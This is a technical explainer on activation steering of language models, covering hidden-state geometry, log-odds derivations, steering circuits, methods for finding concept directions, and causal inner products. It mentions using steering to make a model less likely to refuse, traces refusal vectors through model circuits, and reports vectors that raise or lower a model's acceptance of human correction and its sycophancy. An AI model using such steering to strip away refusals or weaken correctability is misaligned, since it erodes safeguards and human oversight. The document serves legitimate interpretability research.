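# Steering language models by adding concept vectors, and how the choice of geometry matters

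## What adding a vector to a hidden state does to the text

Activation steering controls a language model as it generates text by adding a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's hidden state, which is the numbers it holds for the text so far. Depending on the vector, this can make the text more French, for example, or make the model less likely to refuse, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. In an early demonstration, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gave a model the opening "I hate you because". The model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" when unsteered, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when a vector for love was added.

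Steering requires access to the model's internals, so only people who run open-weight models or build their own can use it. Adding the vector is trivial, but choosing it is harder, because a vector that makes "queen" more likely may also make capital letters, French or nonsense more likely. Separating these effects would normally involve comparing the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, but how to define length and angle in a model's hidden states is less clear than it seems.

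### From text to hidden states and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta that is often used in steering research, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. "King" is a single token there, while "princess" splits into "prin" and "cess". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a model processes tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token (4,096 numbers long in LLaMA-2-7B) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is the hidden state, or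 activation.

The final hidden state of the latest token is called the context embedding. The model also stores an unembedding vector for each token in the vocabulary, and these vectors form the unembedding matrix. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the context embedding. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all tokens. The software then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

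Steering inserts one line into this process:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the concept. Studies differ in which token positions they add the vector to. Turner and colleagues added theirs near the start of the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a 2026 study of how frontier models respond, adds one at every position. It uses greedy decoding so that any difference between two outputs comes from α alone.

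### Dot products, angles and inner products

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is √5 for both of these. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Here the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8, so the angle is about 37 degrees. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are at a right angle, or orthogonal. For example, (2, −1) and (1, 2) are orthogonal because their dot product is 2×1 − 1×2 = 0.

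The dot product is only one way to measure angles. An inner product is any rule that turns two vectors into a number, provided that it is symmetric, linear in each vector, and gives every non-zero vector a positive length. Take the rule

5x₁y₁ − 4x₁y₂ − 4x₂y₁ + 5x₂y₂

and apply it to (2, 1) and (1, 2). The result is 10 − 16 − 4 + 10 = 0. Two vectors that stood 37 degrees apart under the ordinary rule are orthogonal under this one, though neither vector has moved.

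### The exact effect at the last layer

If the operator adds the vector to the context embedding itself, one can work out the effect on paper. Write λ for the context embedding and γ_a for the unembedding vector of token a. The softmax gives

P(a) = exp(λ·γ_a) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(λ·γ_y) over every token y. Z is the same for all tokens, so it cancels from the ratio of two probabilities, a step that Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use in their proofs. Taking the logarithm of the ratio leaves the log-odds of a over b:

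log [P(a) / P(b)] = λ·(γ_a − γ_b)

Now put λ + αv in place of λ. The dot product splits into the old log-odds and a second term,

α v·(γ_a − γ_b)

and that second term is the whole effect of steering on the choice between a and b. It does not depend on the context.

Suppose a model's odds of "queen" against "king" are 1 to 9, and α v·(γ_queen − γ_king) is 3. Steering then adds 3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, and makes them about 2.2 to 1 in favour of "queen". If the odds had started at 1 to 9,000, the same shift would have raised them to only about 1 to 450, and a reader would have noticed no change in the output. The same steering strength can therefore visibly change the output for one prompt but not for another.

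The formula determines the ratio between two words' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. For example, "queen" might start at 5 per cent, "king" at 45 and "people" at 50. If the vector raises the logit of "queen" by 3 and that of "people" by 4 but leaves "king" unchanged, "queen" goes from trailing "king" by 9 to 1 to leading it by 2.2 to 1. But "people" rises to 95 per cent, and "queen" falls to 3.5. Someone who checked only the ratio of "queen" to "king" would think the steering had worked, even though "queen" became less likely.

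A well-chosen vector gives a much cleaner result. Park and colleagues added a male-to-female vector to LLaMA-2-7B's context embedding for the prompt "Long live the". Without the vector, the most likely next token was "king", followed by "King". At a strength of 0.2, "queen" ranked first and "king" fifth. By 0.4, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". The vector moved a range of female words up the ranking, although it was derived from pairs of single words.

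Most real models normalize the final hidden state, meaning they rescale it to a standard size, before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. The formula is exact for a vector added after normalization. If a large v is added just before normalization, the rescaling also shrinks the original hidden state's contribution, and the log-odds no longer grow linearly with α.

### Why a middle layer has no such formula

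Most practitioners steer well below the top of the stack, where later layers still have to process the altered hidden state. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the resulting logits as

LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

in which h is the unsteered final hidden state, LN is the normalization and W the unembedding matrix. The term αv survives to the top because every layer adds to the running total and never overwrites it. R(α) collects everything that the later layers compute differently because of the push. Those layers contain attention, further normalizations and non-linear functions, so R(α) has no simple expression, and it varies with the prompt. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) puts the same point in practical terms: one can reuse a fixed vector across contexts, but its effect depends on the hidden state it meets and on the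 computation that follows.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) measured how the shift caused by a steering vector changes in later layers. They trained vectors for mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time, and compared hidden states with and without them. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer mathematics model, the shift was still almost uniform across tokens one layer later, with cosines of at least 0.8 between the shifts at individual tokens and the average shift. The shifts varied more in later layers, though the cosines stayed above 0.3. The shift arriving at a later layer was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained for that layer, so I would not assume that a vector found at one layer will work at another.

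Middle layers seem to be useful partly because the layers after them can still process the added vector. *From Behavior to Mechanism* intervenes at layer 40 so that half the network remains to do this. A vector added at the last layer can only favour the tokens it happens to align with. Turner and colleagues report that middle layers work best in general, although their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48, where it raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

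A vector added at the last layer can change a whole answer by changing one token, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3 to 29.4 per cent. Its largest effect by far was to make the answer begin with the word "To". When the researchers removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. After "To", the model writes something like "To solve this" and then a worked solution. The log-odds formula describes the first step exactly, but the rest depends on how the model continues the changed text. A vector added at a middle layer also affects later tokens more directly, because attention at later positions uses the altered hidden states of earlier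 ones.

### The circuits a steering vector acts through

Even if R(α) has no formula, we can still study which parts of the network produce it. Attention consists of many parallel heads, each of which does two largely separate jobs (McCormick, 2025). The query-key (QK) circuit computes how much weight each earlier token receives, and the output-value (OV) circuit computes what a token contributes given that weight.

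In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced a refusal vector through three chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another's input, ran the same text with and without steering, and scored each edge by how much it contributed to the change in the next-word choice. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the edges were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect, while the remaining edges together recovered almost none of it.

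They then disabled one route at a time. To freeze the QK circuit, they ran each step unsteered, stored the attention weights and used them in the steered run. This reduced steering performance by only 8.83 per cent on average. Freezing the attention values in the same way reduced it by 64 per cent, and removing the vector from the inputs to the MLPs reduced it by 45 per cent. So the refusal vector mostly leaves the attention pattern unchanged and acts on what the heads pass along and what the MLPs compute.

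Part of the effect on the values comes from a head multiplying the steering vector by a fixed matrix, which gives the same product for every prompt apart from its size. When Cheng and colleagues compared these products with the unembedding vectors, the product from one head in the Gemma model matched "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The steering vector itself had matched only meaningless strings such as "httphttps".

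A low cosine between two steering vectors is weak evidence that they do different things. The researchers built refusal vectors by three different methods, and the cosines between them were modest, from 0.10 to 0.42. But the vectors worked through circuits that overlapped by about 90 per cent or more, and each vector kept most of its effect when confined to another's circuit.

These results concern one concept, steered at one layer in each model. But Sinii and colleagues found something similar for mathematical reasoning. Their vector for the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model also left the attention pattern intact and worked largely through the MLP. The results were less clear in a Llama model, and no single head accounted for the part of the gain that passed through attention.

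### Three meanings of "linear"

The assumption that adding one fixed vector can turn text French is not obviously true. It is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in their vector spaces. Park and colleagues observe that researchers have meant three different things by this hypothesis.

In the subspace sense, differences between words that vary in the same concept all lie along one line, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". In the measurement sense, a linear probe can detect the concept. The dot product of the hidden state with some direction gives the log-odds that the output will be, for instance, in French. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts as they were. Only the intervention sense implies that steering will work, but people often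 treat evidence for the other two as evidence that it will.

An example from the same paper shows how measuring a concept differs from intervening on it. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could include some maleness in its direction and still detect French well. But adding that direction to the hidden state may shift the text toward men as well as toward French.

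Braun distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts correspond approximately to directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all do. He considers the weak version well supported and the strong one almost certainly false for language models. Anyone who wants to steer a model therefore has to check each concept separately.

### From word analogies to steering vectors

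The subspace sense is the oldest of the three. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a method that gives each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it, and found that "king" − "man" + "woman" is close to "queen". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) presents steering as the same idea applied to the residual stream. The problem of side effects is nearly as old. Braun recalls that in such word vectors "doctor" − "man" + "woman" is close to "nurse", because the direction for gender overlaps with directions for occupation.

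Early methods for changing a language model's hidden states required a separate optimization for each new goal. The Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020 used a separate classifier for each attribute to adjust the states during generation, and in 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by gradient descent. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which needs no such search. It runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other at a chosen layer. It then multiplies the difference by a strength and adds the result to the hidden states while the model processes a new prompt. In one of their tests on OPT, an open model from Meta, this cut a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text less fluent, raising a disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8.

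A single pair of prompts differs in more than the intended concept, so the resulting vector also captures incidental differences in wording. To reduce this problem, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one for the target behaviour and one for its opposite. They added the averaged vector at every position after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the probability of answers that accept correction by humans rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with the vector added and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, changed little in that test, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Larger multipliers made the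 generated text worse.

### Which vector to add, and what "orthogonal" should mean

Averaging removes noise from a direction, but the log-odds formula shows why that direction may still be the wrong one to add. Suppose a model has two dimensions, in which γ_queen − γ_king is (2, 1) and γ_King − γ_king is (1, 2). Adding (2, 1) to make text more female raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 5 per unit of strength, but it also raises those of "King" over "king" by 4, so the text also becomes more capitalized. Adding (2, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 3 and leaves those of "King" over "king" unchanged, even though its cosine with (2, 1), the direction that defines the concept, is only 0.6.

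In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call the common practice of adding a probe's direction directly to the hidden state "Euclidean steering". They object that a probe is made to measure hidden states, and that its direction can also be used to move them only if ordinary lengths and angles are the right ones for that space.

Training gives no reason to expect the directions for separate concepts, such as gender and capitalization, to be at right angles. Park and colleagues point out that one can multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and every context embedding by the inverse of its transpose without changing the dot products between them. These dot products are the logits, so the original and transformed models would produce identical text. But the transformation can change the angles between unembedding vectors, so the directions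 for gender and capitalization might be 37 degrees apart in one model and at a right angle in the other.

One proposal is to choose the inner product so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and capitalization, are orthogonal. Another is to move the hidden state along a curve instead of a straight line. Both methods first need a direction for the concept, which is usually derived from pairs of words or contexts that differ in only one respect.

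## Finding the concept's direction from pairs that differ in one respect

The words "king" and "queen" are both English, singular, lower-case nouns for a monarch, but they differ in gender. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's should cancel most of what they share and leave a direction for gender. Averaging over several such pairs makes this direction less noisy. Park and colleagues gave this old method precise definitions, and other researchers have since tried to extend it to concepts that no pair of words can express.

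### Concepts that can vary independently

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values and put the values in order, so that male⇒female and female⇒male are the same concept with opposite signs. Changing only the concept's value turns one output into another, such as "king" into "queen" or "man" into "woman", and the two outputs form a counterfactual pair. This definition assumes that the concept's value can be determined from the word alone, as "king" implies male.

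Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot switch to both French and Russian at once. We can therefore require that a vector for French not change gender, but it would be odd to require that it not change how English or Russian the text is.

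### Why the direction works as a probe

If a concept is linear in the subspace sense, the unembedding vectors of all its counterfactual pairs differ in one direction, γ_W, which Park and colleagues call its unembedding representation. Then

γ_queen − γ_king = c γ_W

for some positive number c, and the same holds for every other pair, each with its own c. The number has to be positive because the order of the pair matters: "king" minus "queen" points toward male.

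If such a direction exists, it is automatically a linear probe for the concept. The proof takes one step. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·(γ_queen − γ_king), where λ is the context embedding. Replacing the bracket with c γ_W gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = c λ·γ_W

The single number λ·γ_W therefore determines which word the model favours in every pair. Suppose λ·γ_W is 0.5, and c is 2 for "king" and "queen" but 1 for "man" and "woman". The odds are then about 2.7 to 1 for "queen" over "king" and 1.6 to 1 for "woman" over "man". We can obtain this probe from pairs of words alone, without labelled texts.

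Park and colleagues checked this on LLaMA-2-7B with a French⇒Spanish direction built from 35 word pairs. They took a little over 200 passages in each language from Wikipedia and computed the dot product of each context embedding with the direction. The values were negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones, as the theorem predicts. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages.

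### A test on 27 concepts

The differences between the two words in real pairs are never exactly parallel, so Park and colleagues estimated each concept's direction as the average of its pairs' differences and tested whether the pairs lined up with it better than chance. They used 27 concepts: 22 from a standard collection of word analogies, such as noun⇒plural and country⇒capital, four pairs of languages, and one contrast between common words and rarer synonyms. The number of word pairs per concept ranged from 4 for pronoun⇒possessive ("he", "his") to 63 for noun⇒plural, with 11 for male⇒female.

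A pair's difference tends to align with an average that includes it, which would exaggerate the measured alignment. So the researchers left out each pair in turn, recomputed the direction from the others, and projected the omitted pair's difference onto it. For comparison, they also projected the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs. The counterfactual pairs aligned substantially better than the random ones for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

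This is good evidence that the pairs share a direction, but weaker evidence that the direction contains only one concept. Thing⇒colour also passed, although "ant" and "black" differ in far more than one respect. The differences may line up because the second word is always a colour. The French⇒German pair "ami" and "Freund" differs in capitalization as well as language, because German capitalizes its nouns.

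Tokenization also causes problems. Each unembedding vector belongs to a single token, so words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, such as "princess", cannot be used. Some single-token words are also pieces of unrelated words. For example, the French words "bas" and "est" are tokens in "basalt" and "estuary", so their vectors partly reflect English. Park and colleagues could discard the split words but had no remedy for the shared ones, which they say add a lot of noise.

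*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains why training might make the differences parallel. In its model, a context determines some concepts and leaves others open. Suppose that the log-odds of female over male are the same in all contexts that leave gender open, whichever pair of words expresses the choice. Then γ_queen − γ_king and γ_woman − γ_man have the same dot product with each of these context embeddings, so the two differences can differ only by a vector orthogonal to all of those embeddings.

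That condition holds when concepts are independent in the training data, which is a strong assumption for real text. Jiang and colleagues therefore also analyze gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. They prove that it moves the differences for one concept toward a common direction even when the log-odds don't match, although the proof uses a simplified loss and keeps the context embeddings fixed.

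### Pairs of prompts instead of words

Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that many concepts have no suitable word pair. For example, the statement "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token makes it so. They add that word pairs are ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and rank in a pack of cards.

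An alternative method called SAND starts from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one. It subtracts one prompt's hidden state from the other's, scales each difference to length 1, and adds up the results. The scaling stops a few pairs with large differences from dominating the sum. The sum's direction is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the concept's direction, provided that the scaled differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around it, which is like a bell curve wrapped onto a sphere.

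Scaling to length 1 requires a definition of length. Nguyen and Leng tried the ordinary definition and one based on Park and colleagues' causal inner product. The two gave nearly the same direction, and both directions were close to the plain average of the differences, especially from the middle layers upward. In SAND, geometry only determines how much weight each pair gets, not the differences themselves, so this result doesn't show that geometry is unimportant for steering.

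The researchers also compared SAND with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They computed directions from the word pairs of Park and colleagues and used them to steer the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B. The SAND directions changed the output as intended, but the PCA directions for male⇒female and lower⇒upper case changed it in the opposite way. A principal component has no inherent sign, so choosing the wrong sign could explain both reversals, but not why the PCA direction for French⇒Spanish made the text more capitalized.

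It is hard to write pairs of prompts that differ only in style. If the formal examples are about law and the informal ones about football, the difference between them will partly reflect the topic. To avoid this, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, fine-tune a copy of the model on one style with LoRA, a method that trains a small update to the weights. They then run the same input through the original and the copy and subtract one set of activations from the other.

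With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the rated difficulty of explanations to 8.42 out of 10, compared with 8.00 for an ordinary difference of means. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the rating only to 7.90, while not averaging over all the generated tokens lowered it to 4.26. In this test, the choice of tokens to average over mattered much more than perfect matching.

### How correlated concepts get into a direction

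Most datasets contain no pairs, only examples with the concept and examples without it. In the earlier case of French text that is mostly about men, suppose that a hidden state has just two coordinates, one that is 1 for French and 0 for English, and one that is 1 for men and 0 for women. If 50 per cent of the English texts and 80 per cent of the French texts are about men, the average hidden states are (0, 0.5) for English and (1, 0.8) for French. Their difference is (1, 0.3), which points partly towards maleness. If each French text is instead paired with its English translation, every difference is (1, 0), and so is the average difference.

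A trained probe also gives gender some weight, because gender helps predict the language when the language coordinate is noisy. Park and colleagues argue that a direction from word pairs does not reflect such correlations, and so might be seen as an ideal probe.

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a second difference between the examples can produce the wrong direction. The experiment looked for the direction that distinguishes singular from plural subjects. In the training data, 95 per cent of the singular subjects were simple phrases such as "The grandfather", while 95 per cent of the plural ones had a relative clause. At layer 10 of GPT-2, the difference of means classified 93.3 per cent of new examples correctly when they followed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the pattern disappeared and to 6 per cent when it reversed,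 compared with 19.2 per cent for logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. The difference of means had been detecting the relative clause almost exclusively.

Karlekar and colleagues distinguish this problem from a second one, in which the model really does encode a concept differently in different kinds of text. Methods that force a single direction to work everywhere address only the first problem, and in this test they did little better than logistic regression. The researchers' own method, CARE, gives each kind of text the direction

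w₀ + w_z

where w₀ is shared by all kinds of text and w_z is a correction for kind z, at a right angle to w₀. It fits both parts together. If the kind of text is unknown, one can use w₀ alone. In the GPT-2 test, w₀ still classified 84.5 per cent of the examples correctly after the reversal.

CARE had the best accuracy in 28 of 30 settings, which covered grammar, refusal and toxicity in four models. Its advantage in steering was smaller. It changed the model's preferred continuation most strongly in 19 settings. The difference of means did so in the other 11, including the reversed GPT-2 test, even though it misclassified nearly everything there. CARE also failed in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where the accuracy of w₀ fell to 44.5 per cent after the reversal, which is worse than guessing.

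The method also needs someone to label the kinds of text in advance, but with those labels its directions transfer fairly well. Karlekar and colleagues took refusal directions from Gemma-2B and tested them on 400 prompts from a different dataset. The shared direction reached 79.7 per cent accuracy, against 66.5 per cent for the best alternative. Collecting examples from several sources is a simpler precaution. *RepBench* (2026), which builds contrasts out of public benchmarks, found that adding independent sources improved transfer to other benchmarks on all 12 models tested.

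### AxBench compares the methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers in each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each method had 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each output three separate scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an output that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each concept, on different instructions from those used for the final score.

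| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instruction written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuned edits to the hidden states | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights trained (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Small trained update to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
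| Difference of means | Average with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Ready-made feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, reselected | Feature that best detects the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | Direction of greatest variation among examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Classifier weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
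| Supervised steering vector | Vector trained only to make the example responses likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. It finds the features without labelled data, and a language model usually labels them afterwards. The difference of means outperformed these features on 58.7 per cent of concepts, ReFT-r1 did so on 81.8 per cent, and prompting did so on 94.5 per cent.

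The difference of means and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. Choosing a sparse-autoencoder feature by how well it detects a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Detection scores are therefore a poor guide to which direction to add.

AxBench does not show how well counterfactual pairs work, because its examples are not pairs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that contain the concept, and Gemma wrote the ones that don't, in answer to different instructions. The difference of means therefore includes whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's, and matched pairs might have done better. The benchmark also covers only English, as *CLaS-Bench* (2026) points out.

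Newer work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes the hidden states by running the model on the same response with and without the steering instruction, then subtracting one set of hidden states from the other. The change was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. They trained a vector to imitate the prompt's effect, together with a small function that sets the steering strength at each token from its hidden state. This method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. The training data are effectively counterfactual pairs, since each pair of prompts differs only in the target attribute.

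In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the features had poor labels. They labelled features by checking which ones were active in Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with a topic, such as "baseball". With these labels, the features steered almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. However, they filtered for features likely to steer well and kept only the 50 best matches, so they tested easier concepts than AxBench did.

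In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained shift scored 0.867 on the 500 AxBench concepts with the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.914 for LoRA. LoRA had scored about 0.64 on that model in the original AxBench study, so steering scores from different papers are not comparable even on the same benchmark.

### A direction that detects personality but barely steers it

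In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) give a detailed example of how a direction can be good at detecting a trait without being equally good at steering. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. The answers gave each character a score for the Big Five traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. They then had the model answer other questions in character, recorded its hidden states, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait.

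As probes, these directions cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the two ends of each trait, even though the adjectives had not been used to fit them. To test steering, the researchers showed the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. Adding the extraversion direction moved the choices steadily from one end to the other, but only when the direction came from hidden states averaged over the whole prompt. The direction from the prompt's last token did not steer reliably, although it had separated the adjectives well. Directions of greatest variation, which the researchers found with a method closely related to PCA, did not steer reliably either.

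When a sentence in the prompt described an extraverted character, even the best direction had no visible effect on multiple-choice answers at any strength that still produced coherent text. It also had little effect on open-ended answers, such as descriptions of a difficult decision. That evidence is weak, because Frising and Balcells judged the open-ended answers by reading through samples, and personality may not show much in such answers anyway.

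## Choosing the inner product

The simplest way to steer toward a concept W is to add its direction γ_W, found from pairs of words, to the context embedding. In the earlier example, gender had the direction (2, 1) and capitalization had (1, 2). Adding (2, 1) also made the text more capitalized, while adding (2, −1) did not. An inner product fitted to the model is a general way to find vectors like (2, −1). Park and colleagues estimate one using only the unembedding vectors and no text.

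### Training does not determine the angles

As mentioned earlier, one can multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context embedding by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of A's transpose, without changing any logit. The matrices cancel:

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ

Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change the probabilities either, because it changes all the logits in a given context by the same amount. Training scores a model only by its probabilities, so all these versions get the same score.

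For example, let A have the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). A maps the gender direction (2, 1) to (3, 0) and the capitalization direction (1, 2) to (0, 3), so the angle between them grows from about 37 degrees to 90. The context embedding (3, 0) becomes (2, 1), and its dot products with the two directions are 6 and 3 both before and after the change.

In the original version, each unit of the gender direction we add raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 5 and of "King" over "king" by 4, as before. In the transformed version, the increases are 9 and 0. The two models write identical text when unsteered, but the same steering method has the side effect of promoting capitalization only in the original.

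Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace the problem to a confusion between steering vectors and probes. A steering vector is a displacement of the hidden state, so it changes with the coordinates in the same way as the hidden states do, while a probe has to change in the opposite way to keep its readings the same. Both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length, so people often use one as the other. Yao and colleagues prove that no single rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under every change of coordinates, except the useless rule that always returns zero. An inner product provides a conversion, but the researcher has to choose which inner product to use.

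A difference of means between hidden states is already a displacement, so it needs no conversion. This may be one reason it steered better than probe weights in AxBench, although AxBench did not test this explanation.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that model, but argue that anyone who draws wider conclusions from these angles must show that they are stable across training runs. Someone who only wants to steer one model can ignore other runs, but still has to check that ordinary angles work in that model.

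### The conditions for a clean steering vector

In principle, one could find a steering vector from pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". If two contexts differ in how likely they make female words but not in any concept that is causally separable from gender, the difference between their embeddings is a suitable vector. Such pairs are hard to find in practice, so Park and colleagues derive equivalent conditions that involve only word directions. A clean steering vector λ_W for the concept W must satisfy

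λ_W·γ_W > 0

λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is causally separable from W

These conditions follow from the log-odds formula. Adding λ_W to the context embedding changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by a positive multiple of λ_W·γ_W, and the log-odds of "King" over "king" by a positive multiple of λ_W·γ_Z. The text therefore becomes more female only if λ_W·γ_W is positive, and its capitalization stays the same only if λ_W·γ_Z is zero.

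In a d-dimensional space, the conditions can fully determine the direction of λ_W. Each separable concept rules out one dimension, so if there are d − 1 of them, and their directions together with γ_W span the space, λ_W must lie on a single line. The requirement that λ_W·γ_W be positive then determines which way λ_W points along that line.

The intervention theorem follows by substitution. After steering with strength α,

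log [P(King) / P(king)] = k (λ + αλ_W)·γ_Z = k λ·γ_Z

where k is a positive number that depends on the pair. The strength has dropped out, so "King" and "king" keep their relative odds however hard one pushes. The corresponding log-odds for "queen" over "king" rise in a straight line with α.

The theorem covers only the odds between the two words in a pair, so steering could still raise the probability of "people" while lowering the probabilities of both words, as in the earlier example. Park and colleagues criticize their earlier method for this in their 2026 work on softmax, and propose dual steering partly in response.

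### A clean vector has to be longer

Suppose two concepts have the directions γ_W = (1, 0) and γ_Z = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6.

| Vector added | Change along W | Change along Z | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 1.25 |

Adding γ_W changes Z by 0.6 for every unit it changes W. Adding the vector (1, −0.75) has the same effect on W without changing Z, but this vector is 25 per cent longer than γ_W.

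In general, if the angle between the directions is θ, then γ_Z is (cos θ, sin θ). The clean vector that moves W by 1 is (1, −cos θ / sin θ), and its length is

√(1 + cos²θ / sin²θ) = 1 / sin θ

A steering vector that changes one concept without affecting a second must be longer when the angle between their directions is smaller. Its relative length is 1 at 90 degrees, 2 at 30 degrees and almost 6 at 10 degrees. If the directions nearly coincide, the vector becomes so long that a small side effect on the second concept may be preferable. A longer vector also has a larger effect on any other concept that was not deliberately protected.

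Many small overlaps can add up. Suppose 25 protected concepts have mutually orthogonal directions, and each has a cosine of only 0.15 with γ_W. Together they account for a component of γ_W of length √25 × 0.15 = 0.75, which the clean vector must exclude. The relevant θ is then 41 degrees, although each concept is 81 degrees from γ_W, and the clean vector has to be about 1.5 times as long.

### Turning orthogonality into a formula

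Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as any inner product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. One can write it as γ_WᵀMγ_Z, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. Once M is known, the clean steering vector is

λ_W = Mγ_W

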